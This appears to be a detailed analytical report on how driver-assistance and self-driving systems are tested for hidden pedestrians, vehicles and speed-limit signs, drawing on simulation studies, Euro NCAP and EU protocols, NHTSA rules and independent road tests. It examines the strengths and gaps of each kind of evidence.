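To measure how much time a planner loses by being cautious, researchers need to compare two planners that differ only in whether they allow for people they can't see, usually over more than one crossing. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the planner that ignored hidden traffic crashed at an intersection with a blocked view, while the one that allowed for it crossed in 12.5 seconds. The crashed car has no crossing time to compare with, so this test can't measure how much time the cautious planner lost.

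Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring progress separately, with the hidden road user removed. They compared three versions of a simple planner. One reacts only to visible traffic, another adds imagined hidden road users, and the third just drives more slowly. The table covers encounters in which their search found no safe manoeuvre after the road user appeared, but found one for a car that could have seen the danger earlier. The last column converts the distance shortfall into time at the reactive planner's average speed.

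| Hidden road user | Planner | Collisions (%) | Distance in 4 s (m) | Time lost (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Reacts only | 100 | 40.9 | – |
| Pedestrian | Imagines hidden road users | 23.7 | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| Pedestrian | Drives more slowly | 11.6 | 23.9 | 1.7 |
| Cyclist | Reacts only | 100 | 42.8 | – |
| Cyclist | Imagines hidden road users | 32.6 | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| Cyclist | Drives more slowly | 21.2 | 24.1 | 1.7 |
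| Vehicle | Reacts only | 100 | 62.7 | – |
| Vehicle | Imagines hidden road users | 16.0 | 49.3 | 0.9 |
| Vehicle | Drives more slowly | 11.1 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

The reactive planner's 100 per cent crash rate results from the choice of encounters and does not measure how often it would crash on a real street. A car that slows for a parked van, however, loses time whether or not anybody is behind the van. At 2.3 seconds per van, a car that passed 50 parked vans a day would lose about two minutes, and somewhat more if it was still driving slowly after the four seconds.

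Planning around imagined road users did not clearly beat driving more slowly. With hidden pedestrians and cyclists, the slower planner had fewer collisions and also got further. Planning around imagined road users saved time only when the hidden road users were vehicles, and it still led to slightly more collisions. Many runs that avoided a collision with the hidden road user still did not pass the test. The planner that used imagined pedestrians passed only 9.9 per cent of the hidden-pedestrian tests, because a run doesn't count as a pass if the car arrives too late to meet the pedestrian or hits something else.

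Training can improve on this trade-off. Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver on examples of safe manoeuvres and tested it on encounters where a collision was still avoidable after the road user appeared. It collided in 23.7 per cent of them, compared with 78.4 per cent for a version trained only on ordinary driving. With no hazard present, it covered 58 metres in eight seconds, compared with 71 for the other version. Lower speed doesn't explain the whole gain, because in the roughly 115 tests where it travelled at least as far as the other version, it still collided in only 42 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the other version.

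### From the simulator to a real car

Luo and colleagues tested ReCogDrive in a full-size vehicle on a closed track, without further training, using a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, and the version with only open-loop training passed in four. The version with both open-loop and closed-loop training passed in two, although it had performed best in simulation. With only five trials each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

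The most successful version was travelling at a median of 2.9 m/s when the dummy appeared, compared with 4.0 m/s for the original, and had 3.6 seconds left instead of 1.9. So it also slowed down early in a real vehicle, at least below about 16 km/h. None of the versions stopped completely.

Results from simulation may not transfer to real roads, partly because the images are artificial. A network can learn details of CARLA's textures and lighting that don't exist on real roads. Rebuilt footage looks more realistic, but image quality tends to drop as the car moves away from the path of the original cameras. Rankings also depend on the simulator. *LaWanle* (2026) tested driving models on simple turns, and every model with a home benchmark passed more turns there than on any other benchmark. The planners in Ma and colleagues' tests received the positions of visible road users directly, so those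 results leave out errors in reading images.

Simulated people are also too predictable. A scripted pedestrian typically follows a fixed path at a fixed speed, but a real one may notice the car and step back, or hesitate and then run. Traffic replayed from a recording can't react either. In 124 of Ma and colleagues' 644 closed-loop tests, the inserted road user collided with recorded traffic that could not give way.

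Public benchmarks also test very few systems that people can buy. Wang and colleagues simulated the body and handling of a Tesla Model 3, but none of Tesla's driving software. In a rare exception, *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a test of the model shipped with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on several simulators rebuilt from footage. The testers left the model's weights unchanged, but it has no input for a route, so they had to enter navigation commands as requests to turn. Carmakers run their own simulations privately, and outsiders can't test Tesla's FSD on the parked-car scene in DOS.

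## Track tests with hidden pedestrians and vehicles

In a track test, a production car with its own cameras, software and brakes drives toward a soft dummy that it can hit safely. The camera images are real, unlike those in a simulator, but testers can run only a few scenes, which they usually publish in advance.

Most track tests with hidden road users cover automatic emergency braking, not Level 2 driving. A robot holds the car at a fixed speed until the emergency system activates, so the car gains nothing by slowing down as it approaches a row of parked vehicles. Yet slowing down early is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision. A Level 2 system sets its own speed and could slow down early or accelerate at the wrong moment, so a car can do well in one kind of test and badly in the other.

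### A child behind two parked cars

Euro NCAP, a programme backed by European governments and motoring clubs, publishes star ratings for new cars. Its tests have included a child dummy moving out from behind parked cars since 2016. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) describes the current version of this test.

Two dark cars stand at the near side of the road. The car under test first passes a small SUV, between 1.5 and 1.8 metres high, and then a lower family car. The child dummy crosses just beyond the family car. The protocol limits the length and height of the family car's bonnet, probably because the dummy, about 1.15 metres tall, can be partly visible above it before stepping out.

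The car approaches at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 km/h, and its path may deviate by no more than five centimetres. The dummy moves at 5 km/h, a brisk walking pace, although the protocol describes the child as running. The testers time the dummy so that, if the car didn't brake, it would hit the dummy 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the way across the car's front. The run ends when the car stops, the car hits the dummy, or the dummy is no longer in the car's path. The six speeds and three impact points, each tested by day and by night, make 36 combinations.

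The impact point determines how much time the car has to stop. Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and passes the parked cars at a distance of one metre. From the edge of the parked cars, the child takes 1.0 seconds to reach the 25 per cent point, 1.4 seconds to reach the middle and 1.7 seconds to reach the 75 per cent point. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed in the earlier stopping calculations, the highest speeds from which the car can stop in time are 31, 50 and 69 km/h. At 60 km/h, it can therefore avoid the child only in the 75 per cent run, and in the middle run it hits the child at almost 25 km/h.

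Euro NCAP gives partial credit for hitting the dummy more slowly. For a run at 60 km/h, the bands are:

| Impact speed (km/h) | Colour | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Green | 1.00 |
| Up to 10 | Yellow | 0.75 |
| Over 10, up to 20 | Orange | 0.50 |
| Over 20, up to 30 | Brown | 0.25 |
| Over 30 | Red | 0 |

The car in the example would get a quarter of the credit for its middle run. A car with four green results, one yellow and one brown in the six standard daytime runs would average 0.83. The standard runs carry one point by day and one by night, so this car would earn 0.83 points for the daytime runs. Including the extra runs and variations described below, the hidden-child tests account for 2.5 of the 60 points for frontal collisions.

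The manufacturer predicts a colour for each of the 36 combinations, and Euro NCAP runs only some of them. Separately for day and night, it randomly selects three standard runs and two from an "extended range" of harder speeds and impact points, skipping any combination predicted red. Impact speeds may differ from the prediction by up to 2 km/h. If a run doesn't match the prediction, the manufacturer can pay for two more attempts, and both must succeed.

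The penalty for wrong predictions depends on the evidence behind them. If only one of three standard runs matches the manufacturer's prediction, a manufacturer that supplied predicted colours without evidence loses all the points for the standard runs, while one that supported its predictions with approved simulations keeps a third of those points.

### Hidden cars, motorcycles and cyclists

The 2026 protocol also uses parked vehicles to hide cars and motorcycles that are about to cross a junction. It awards more points for these tests than for those with hidden pedestrians and cyclists.

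| Hidden road user | Its speed (km/h) | Speed of the car under test (km/h) | Points for standard runs | Partial credit for a slower impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 5 | 10–60 | 2 | Yes |
| Cyclist | 10 | 10–60 | 2 | Yes |
| Car | 20–80 | 20–80 | 6 | No |
| Motorcycle | 20–80 | 20–80 | 6 | No |

The test leaves out some combinations of the speeds in the last two rows. Tests with a target faster than 60 km/h are normally too risky for the equipment, so manufacturers supply evidence from simulation or their own tracks.

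In the junction tests, three vehicles are parked one metre apart beside the car's route, with an SUV closest to the junction. The edge of this row is 2 metres from the car's line of travel when the target comes from the near side and 5.5 metres when the target comes from the far side. In the extended range, Euro NCAP removes the parked vehicles.

A simple formula gives the warning time for a target that would reach the crossing point at the same moment as the car:

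T = s/u + D/v

Here s is the distance from the car's line of travel to the parked row, u is the target's speed, D is the distance from the end of the row to the target's path, and v is the car's speed. The formula ignores the short distance from the camera to the front bumper. If both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, a row 2 metres to the side adds only 0.14 seconds of warning, and one 5.5 metres away adds 0.40 seconds. The open stretch D matters more. For the car to stop from 50 km/h under the same braking assumptions, the near-side row must end about 17 metres before the target's path.

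If the row ends 10 metres before the path, the car has 0.86 seconds of warning and can't stop. At 30 km/h, it would have had 1.3 seconds and could have stopped easily. An emergency-braking test at a fixed speed doesn't measure whether a system would have approached at the lower speed.

The protocol also includes "robustness layers", which are changes to the standard scene. For the hidden child, the testers may move the dummy 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, shorten its run-up by a quarter or turn its path by 20 degrees. They may also have a human rather than a robot operate the steering wheel and accelerator. Euro NCAP randomly selects one of the changes the manufacturer says its system can handle and applies it to the standard runs.

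The faster child makes the test much harder. At 8 km/h, the child reaches the middle of the car's front in 0.86 seconds, and the highest speed from which the car can stop falls from 50 to about 20 km/h. Euro NCAP therefore requires only that the result isn't red. With the slower child, the car must do at least as well as in the standard run.

Other changes include rain, sun glare, different clothing and a different arrangement of parked cars. Manufacturers submit data from real driving for most of these, and Euro NCAP doesn't check them on the track. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes a section on obstruction layouts, but the laboratory tests a layout only if Euro NCAP's secretariat asks. Manufacturers also have little to gain from handling these variations. Ten robustness layers apply to the hidden-child test and share 0.25 points, so proving that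 a system recognises children in different clothes earns 0.025 points out of 60.

### The American rule and rating

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in 2024, will require automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks sold in the United States. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the main requirements are that a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

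In the rule's one hidden-pedestrian test, a child dummy crosses at 5 km/h from behind parked vehicles in daylight while the car approaches at 10 to 50 km/h. The car must not touch the dummy. NHTSA corrected an error in this scenario in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024). The test is stricter than Euro NCAP's in that it gives no credit for reducing the impact speed, but it omits the runs in darkness and at 60 km/h.

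The main deadline for carmakers to comply is September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Two trade articles, FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* and Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*, reported the extension as settled, but the 2029 deadline remains unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

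NHTSA is concerned that manufacturers may be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some models in time. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

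The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, sued over the rule in January 2025, arguing that compliance was practically impossible with available technology, and the case is still pending. The group objects particularly to the 62 mph requirement. To stop from that speed, a car needs about 62 metres and must start responding 2.2 seconds before it would hit the vehicle ahead. At that point a driver can often still steer around it, so a system that brakes this early will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to change lanes. The group predicts "unpredictable and erratic" driving, in Reuters' machine-translated account. The dispute is mainly about vehicles in plain view rather than hidden pedestrians.

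NHTSA also runs a consumer rating, the New Car Assessment Program. In December 2024, it added tests of pedestrian emergency braking, lane keeping, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention. The tests were due to start with 2026 models but were postponed by one model year (Federal Register, 2025). In May 2026, NHTSA announced that later-release 2026 Tesla Model Ys had passed them (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle to Pass*).

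The benchmark's new tests cover warnings and brief interventions that work while a person drives. They don't assess Tesla's FSD, though the benchmark's name could suggest otherwise. NHTSA's 2022 proposal for the pedestrian part included a child running out from behind parked vehicles. Passing the tests is useful evidence about emergency braking, but it doesn't show whether FSD slows down in a street where a child might run out.

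### China's rating and its Level 2 standard

The 2024 edition of C-NCAP, China's counterpart to Euro NCAP, also includes crossing tests with an obstructed view. Like Euro NCAP's, these tests rate emergency braking.

China has gone further than the United States in planning rules for Level 2 systems themselves. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for driver assistance that combines steering with speed control, which would apply to new models from January 2027. The draft requires tests on tracks and public roads, which makes it closer to the UN regulation described earlier, with its motorway cut-out and crossing-bicycle tests, than to FMVSS 127.

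### ADAC's child in reflective clothing

In October 2026 ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, published a night test of emergency braking in six cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. ecomento's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) describes the method, which ADAC based on Euro NCAP's night tests.

ADAC first used adult and child dummies in ordinary dark clothing to find the highest speed at which each car could still avoid a collision. It then repeated the runs at that speed with different clothing. All six cars avoided the adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When it wore standard reflective workwear, like that of road crews and paramedics, almost every car recognised it too late or not at all. The results were just as poor for the child dummy with reflective clothing and a school bag.

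The CLA was the only car that recognised the child dummy in reflective clothing when it ran out from behind a parked car. According to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, the CLA also had trouble with the workwear, either warning too late or braking only partially and still hitting the dummy. Some accounts mention only its success with the child dummy.

Every system recognised the child in dark clothing, and the ordinary reflective vest caused no trouble, so neither the parked car nor reflective material alone can explain the failures. ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground interfere with the software, its spokesman said in dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. But the child's clothing and bag changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

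Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* adds that some of the six cars used only cameras, while others used cameras and radar. Since nearly all failed, the problem isn't limited to one type of sensor. ADAC thinks the cars detect an object but don't classify it as a person, in which case a software update could help.

ADAC's choice of speeds made the test sensitive to small delays. Suppose a car can only just stop in time from 40 km/h. If it recognises the child a tenth of a second later, it hits her at about 15 km/h, and if it never recognises her, it hits her at 40 km/h. Heute reports that some cars braked too late and others didn't brake at all. Because ADAC tested each car at its own speed, the results can't be used to rank the six cars.

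Emergency braking with pedestrian detection has been compulsory on newly registered cars since July 2026, but the law doesn't require a test with reflective clothing. ADAC still advises people to wear it because it helps human drivers see them, and considers this benefit much greater than the added risk of a braking system error.

### Cut-outs with the assistance switched on

Euro NCAP grades Level 2 assistance separately from its star ratings. Its track tests include cut-outs that reveal a stationary target while the car is under cruise control. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) reports grades of "Very Good" for the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X, and "Moderate" for the Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 and MG ZS.

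These grades also cover how well the system keeps the driver engaged and what it does in an emergency, so a grade of "Moderate" or "Very Good" does not by itself show how well a car handled the cut-out.

The result of a cut-out depends heavily on timing. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, the following car's warning time is

T = τ + g − w,

where τ is how long the vehicle ahead would take to reach the stationary one when it starts to change lane, g is the following car's time gap, and w is how long the vehicle ahead takes to clear the view. At 100 km/h, with τ = 3 seconds and both g and w at 1.5 seconds, the following car gets three seconds, or 83 metres, which is enough to stop with hard braking.

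Cruise control normally brakes more gently. At 5 m/s² the car would need 91 metres to stop, so emergency braking has to take over to stop it in time. If the vehicle ahead moves aside one second later, the following car has only 56 metres and hits the stationary one at about 37 km/h even with hard braking. The assistance system could prevent this collision by leaving a gap of 2.5 seconds instead of 1.5, but other drivers would often move into that space.

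Dongchedi, a Chinese car-information platform, published a much larger test of Level 2 systems in July 2025. Its testers drove 36 cars through six staged hazards on a closed motorway, including a cut-out that revealed a stationary vehicle. No car coped with all six, and a Tesla Model 3 and a Tesla Model X did best, with five each.

Critics objected that speeds and gaps varied between cars, and each car apparently had only one run per hazard. This is a serious weakness in a cut-out test, where a one-second difference can turn a safe stop into a crash, so the results are poor evidence for ranking cars that differ by one or two hazards. Timing is a less likely explanation for why none of the 36 cars handled all six hazards, since the scenes posed quite different problems. The overall scores also combine the cut-out with hazards in plain view, so a car's total doesn't measure how well it handles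 a hidden vehicle.

### The Dawn Project's school bus

In June 2025 the Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's driving software, staged a demonstration in Austin, Texas, with a Model Y using FSD. A school bus stood at the side of the road with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. As the Tesla approached, the organisers pulled a child-sized dummy into the road from behind a parked car. They ran the test eight times, and each time the Tesla passed the bus and hit the dummy.

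Dan O'Dowd, who founded and finances the campaign, also heads Green Hills Software, which sells software to carmakers. His critics see this as a conflict of interest. Tesla had disputed his earlier demonstrations and demanded that he withdraw the videos. In Austin, the organisers chose where the test took place and when the dummy appeared, and no independent laboratory controlled the runs. The person in the driver's seat let the car continue, although FSD requires a driver to intervene.

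The objection about the dummy's timing is fair. If a dummy appears late enough, any car will hit it, so eight collisions with the same setup don't show how often FSD would hit a real child.

The bus, its lights and its stop sign were in plain view, so the timing doesn't explain why the car passed the bus. American drivers must generally stop for these signals because children may be crossing out of sight, and a car that had stopped would have avoided the dummy whatever the timing. So the demonstration is stronger evidence that this version of FSD failed to stop for a visible signal than that it responds too slowly to hidden children. Without the car's internal data, it isn't clear whether this was a perception error or a planning error.

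### What the tracks leave out

Manufacturers know Euro NCAP's scenes and dummies before they design a car. Random selection makes it risky for them to exaggerate a prediction, but they can still tune their software to the published speeds, vehicle sizes and movements. When ADAC changed only what the dummies wore and carried, nearly every system performed worse.

The standard dummy also moves as predictably as the scripted pedestrians in simulators, crossing in a straight line at a steady speed.

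Track conditions also make detection easier. Euro NCAP requires a dry surface, visibility of more than one kilometre and no objects nearby that resemble the dummy. The car may not drive towards or away from direct sunlight during daytime tests. These requirements make results repeatable, but a shopping street contains people, signs and reflections that could delay recognition.

Unlike some simulated tests, Euro NCAP's hidden-child test has no matching version in which the parked cars hide nobody. A system that braked beside every parked car could therefore do well in the test and still be very annoying to drive with. Drivers already complain about false braking. Land Line reports that American truckers have described systems reacting to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a bend.

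None of these tests isolates the effect of memory. In Euro NCAP's scene, the child dummy starts behind the parked cars, so the system has no earlier sighting of it to use. Testing object permanence on a track would require the two scenes already used in simulation, one with the dummy visible before a vehicle hides it and one with the dummy hidden from the start. Testing memory of a lane arrow would require a similar pair of runs. In the first, the car would drive over the arrow before waiting at the lights, and in the second, other vehicles would cover the arrow throughout.

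## Road tests of sign and speed-limit reading

Anyone who drives a new car can check its sign reading on ordinary roads by comparing the speed limit on the dashboard with the number on the sign. When the two differ, the driver usually can't find out why. If the dashboard shows 50 on a 30 km/h street, the camera may have missed or misread the sign, or the software may have used an outdated map instead.

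### From a sign to a number on the dashboard

The software first has to find the sign in the camera image and classify it, and for a speed limit it must also read the number. Early systems separated the digits and recognised them one by one. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) reports that one such system read about 90 per cent of American signs correctly before the car passed them. On French roads it failed on 11 per cent, mostly because image noise or an obstruction kept it from separating the digits.

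Next, the software determines whether the sign applies to the car. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, part of an owner's manual, warns of errors with signs attached to other vehicles or placed between a main road and its exit. A plate under the sign may restrict the limit to lorries, wet roads or school hours. Other signs, such as the one marking the end of a motorway, have no number, so the software needs the country's default limit.

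The dashboard may not show a new limit as soon as the camera has read it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that three production cars showed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign. This makes sense because the limit starts there, but an observer can't tell from the dashboard whether the camera read the sign from 50 metres away or from 10.

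After the camera reads a speed-limit sign, the system holds that limit until another sign, a junction or the map replaces it. OKDIARIO's *Why does the speed limit recognition in your car keep getting it* describes a Citroën C5 Aircross that showed 5 mph for more than three miles after it left a car park. The camera may have read a 5 mph sign correctly, in which case the mistake was to keep applying the limit on the public road.

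### A sign that disappears before the car reaches it

In work presented at NDSS 2025, a computer-security conference, Wang and colleagues tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to disclose which four. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both.

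To test the cars' memory, the researchers showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. If the car had stored a speed limit, the number would appear on the dashboard as the car passed that place. If it had stored a stop sign, the sign would stay on the dashboard until the car passed that place, then disappear.

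Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it was visible for only one second and a one-minute wait followed. The fourth, which recognized only stop signs, lost it every time. In the other three cars, the display changed at the sign's position rather than after a fixed time. Wang and colleagues therefore infer that these cars store a sign's location along with its type. They note that ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds.

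These three cars may therefore still show the limit at the right place if a lorry covers the speed-limit sign after the camera has had one clear second to read it. The experiment is a best case, though, because the camera in a stationary car gets a steady image. A car moving at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that second, and the sign's size and angle in the image change as the car approaches.

The test doesn't show how the cars store the sign, because a distance queue like the one Tesla described in 2021 would keep it through the wait too. The test also doesn't measure how long a car holds a limit after passing the sign.

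Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted the sales of all five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four, and one of those four had no such memory.

### How the EU tests speed-limit reading

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in every new car sold since July 2024. ISA displays the speed limit and either warns a speeding driver or tries to hold the car to the limit. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on when they next start the car. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how to test it.

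One test uses signs that are not in the car's map, mainly to check that the system recognises temporary limits at roadworks. Testers choose at least three different signs, including an electronic one, and drive past each of them faster than the limit it shows. The system must show the correct limit for every sign within two seconds of the car passing it, or within 10 metres at speeds below 20 km/h. The regulation also accepts live information from other vehicles, so the system doesn't have to use a camera.

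A separate test measures reliability over 400 kilometres of public roads. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 per cent of the distance must be in darkness. The score is

correct distance / total distance × 100 per cent,

where the correct distance is the part of the route on which the system had the right limit. To pass, a car needs at least 90 per cent overall and at least 80 per cent on each type of road. The testers and the manufacturer may agree to stop after 300 kilometres if the score has stayed within 5 per cent over the last 50.

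In the two seconds allowed, a car travels 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h. If the limit drops from 90 to 50 km/h and the driver continues at 90, a system that flashes a display before sounding a warning may take two seconds to determine the limit and another three to sound the warning. By then the car is 125 metres past the sign.

The regulation counts a sign only if it is undamaged and uncovered, the weather does not spoil the view, and the sign is in clear view for at least one second. In the earlier example, a parked lorry hides a sign until the car is 20 metres away. The driver has 1.4 seconds to see it, so the sign counts, but the camera in the earlier legibility calculation would have only 0.8 seconds before the sign left its view. If the lorry hid the sign until the car was 12 metres away, the sign would no longer count.

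A system that is always late can still score well when the score is based on distance. Suppose the limit changes every two kilometres and the car shows the old limit for the first 200 metres each time, which takes 14 seconds at 50 km/h. The car still scores 90 per cent. Testers must also check that the car adopts each limit at "a reasonable distance" from where that limit begins, but the regulation gives no figure for this distance.

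### How often the limit is right when it changes

Thatcham Research, a British centre that assesses cars for insurers, scored three cars both ways. Its testers drove them a little over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 kilometres) in just over three weeks. They measured the share of the distance with the correct limit, as the EU does, and also checked whether the display was correct each time the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

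| Car | Correct by distance (%) | Correct when the limit changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4 | 90.3 |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98 | 82.6 |
| MG ZS | 91.3 | 74.3 |

All three cars met the EU's threshold of having the limit right over 90 per cent of the distance driven. Auto Express' headline figure of 25 per cent applies only to the MG at the points where the limit changed. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told the magazine that cars should be right at 90 per cent or more of these changes. Only the BMW met that standard, by a narrow margin.

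The gap between the two scores gives a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. If every wrong display had lasted until the next change, over a stretch of average length, the two error rates would be the same. But the error rate by distance was about a third of the error rate at changes for the MG, a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. Either many errors were brief, as when a car reads a sign late, or they were concentrated on short stretches of road. The published figures can't separate these explanations, and they don't divide the errors into hidden, late, conditional and misread signs.

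Some errors must have been misreadings or bad data. All three cars showed limits that are not legal in Britain: 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. A 5 or 10 may have come from a real sign on private land, but 100 can't have been a correct reading of any British limit. The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low. The BMW made the fewest errors, but they tended to be much larger.

Thatcham warns that a wrong limit can cause harsh braking or acceleration when the system is linked to adaptive cruise control, according to *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026). Al-Ani wants cars to reject limits that don't exist in the country. This would rule out the 100 mph reading but not a 60 mph reading on a 30 mph street.

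A Belgian test shows more clearly where the process failed. In July 2026 Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 kilometres over three days. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. The screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h.

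In these cases the camera had detected and classified the signs, so the error came later, when the software decided which limit applied or how long to keep it. The software could have used an outdated map instead of the camera's reading, or dropped the limit too early. Better image recognition would not fix either problem. The average of 44 km/h is below the displayed 50, so the car may have been following the wrong limit, but FSD can also base its speed partly on surrounding traffic. Johanna.be has a cause to promote, and the results come from a small number of streets. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions about the test, but in September 2026 it released a study reporting that cars using FSD match surrounding traffic and don't speed excessively.

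According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Euro NCAP is introducing road tests of about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries for every car it rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has drafted its own rating. The institute's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026) covers the display, the warnings and whether the system is on when the driver starts the car.

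### Hidden, late and conditional signs

No public study of production cars isolates the effect of signs appearing late. In the closest study, *Experimental Study on the Performance of Motor Vehicles’ Intelligent Speed Assist System*, Yan, Zhang and Zhang (2024) road-tested one car under the EU procedure. The car met the EU requirements, but it recognised signs later at higher speeds.

Processing time alone could explain this. If a sign becomes legible at 41 metres, as in the earlier calculation, and the software needs one second to confirm the number, it finishes 27 metres before the sign at 50 km/h but only 10 metres before it at 110 km/h. Kia's manual warns that a car may be going too fast to recognise a sign in time. But in both cases the sign is in view during the whole approach and doesn't emerge from behind a lorry.

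A direct test would use the same sign and car speed in every run, leave the sign's limit out of the car's map, and uncover the sign when the car was 40, 30, 20 or 10 metres away. Repeated runs would show how often the right number appeared at each distance. Wang and colleagues already showed and hid signs by hand, so the test would not need elaborate equipment.

Hidden signs are also poorly documented. The 2009 study attributed most of its European misses to "noise or occlusion" without separating the two, and the EU excludes covered signs from its tests. Drivers may miss hidden signs too, so testers can't rely on driver reports alone and need an independent list of the signs on the route.

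Some speed limits apply only in certain weather, at certain times of day or to cars towing a trailer. The European Commission does not require systems to account for these conditions. A system that can't should assume the most common condition, and the road test counts that assumption as correct. A car can therefore get full credit even if it ignores a wet-road limit while it is raining.

Limits can also end without a sign. In the Czech Republic a posted limit ends at the next junction, while in Germany and Austria it continues. Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?* explains that the system could use a map to detect when the car has passed a junction, but carmakers don't ask suppliers for this function. The system therefore keeps a correctly read limit for too long. Czech and Polish drivers get warnings about limits that no longer apply, and adaptive cruise control may follow them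 too.

### When the map and the camera disagree

A map can supply the speed limit when the camera has not detected a sign, just as it can supply the direction of a hidden lane arrow. If something covers the sign at a motorway entrance, the car can use its satellite position to tell that it is on a motorway. Maps also help when the car turns into a street with no sign at the corner.

The two sources often conflict because most car maps don't update online and so go out of date. Hana Stolařová, who leads sign-reading development at the supplier Valeo, told Auto.cz that the carmaker decides which source the system gives more weight.

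When the camera and the map give different speed limits, a system that always trusts the same source will sometimes choose the wrong limit. Suppose the map is wrong on 5 per cent of stretches of road and the camera on 3 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. When exactly one of them is wrong, the camera is right about 63 per cent of the time. Beside a motorway exit, where the camera may read a sign meant for the other road, its error rate might rise to 10 per cent. The map would then be right in about 68 per cent of such conflicts. At new roadworks the map is almost certainly wrong, so the system should follow the camera.

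Combining map and camera data doesn't guarantee a good result. Euro NCAP describes the MG ZS Hybrid as using both to handle fixed, variable and temporary limits, yet the MG ZS came last in Thatcham's test. The BMW i5, which came first, also uses both. The Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, according to Al-Ani. It also had trouble with LED signs, which can flicker too fast for people to notice but leave gaps in a camera image.

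Thatcham's results can't show how much a map adds to a camera, because none of the published comparisons ran the same car with its map switched off. The EU's test with unmapped signs comes closest to measuring what a car can do without a map, but it uses only a few clearly visible signs and gives only a pass or fail result.

The European Commission makes manufacturers responsible for keeping speed-limit reading reliable for 14 years after they build the car. They must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years apart from costs such as mobile data. A yearly update can correct a permanent change of limit but will usually miss a temporary limit at roadworks that last three weeks, so the car needs a camera or live data to get temporary limits right.

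## Crash reports and defect investigations

Road and track tests can show that a car misreads signs or fails to stop for a hidden dummy, but not how often such failures hurt people. In the United States, evidence on that comes mainly from crash reports carmakers send to NHTSA, owners' complaints, and investigations NHTSA opens when it notices a pattern. Most of these reports describe what the car did, but not whether its cameras had a clear view of the sign or road user involved.

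### How NHTSA learns of a crash

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag. A crash counts if the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*. At 71 mph (114 km/h), a car travels about 950 metres in that time, so the driver may have taken over well before the crash. If a car runs a red light without hitting anything, the carmaker doesn't have to report it.

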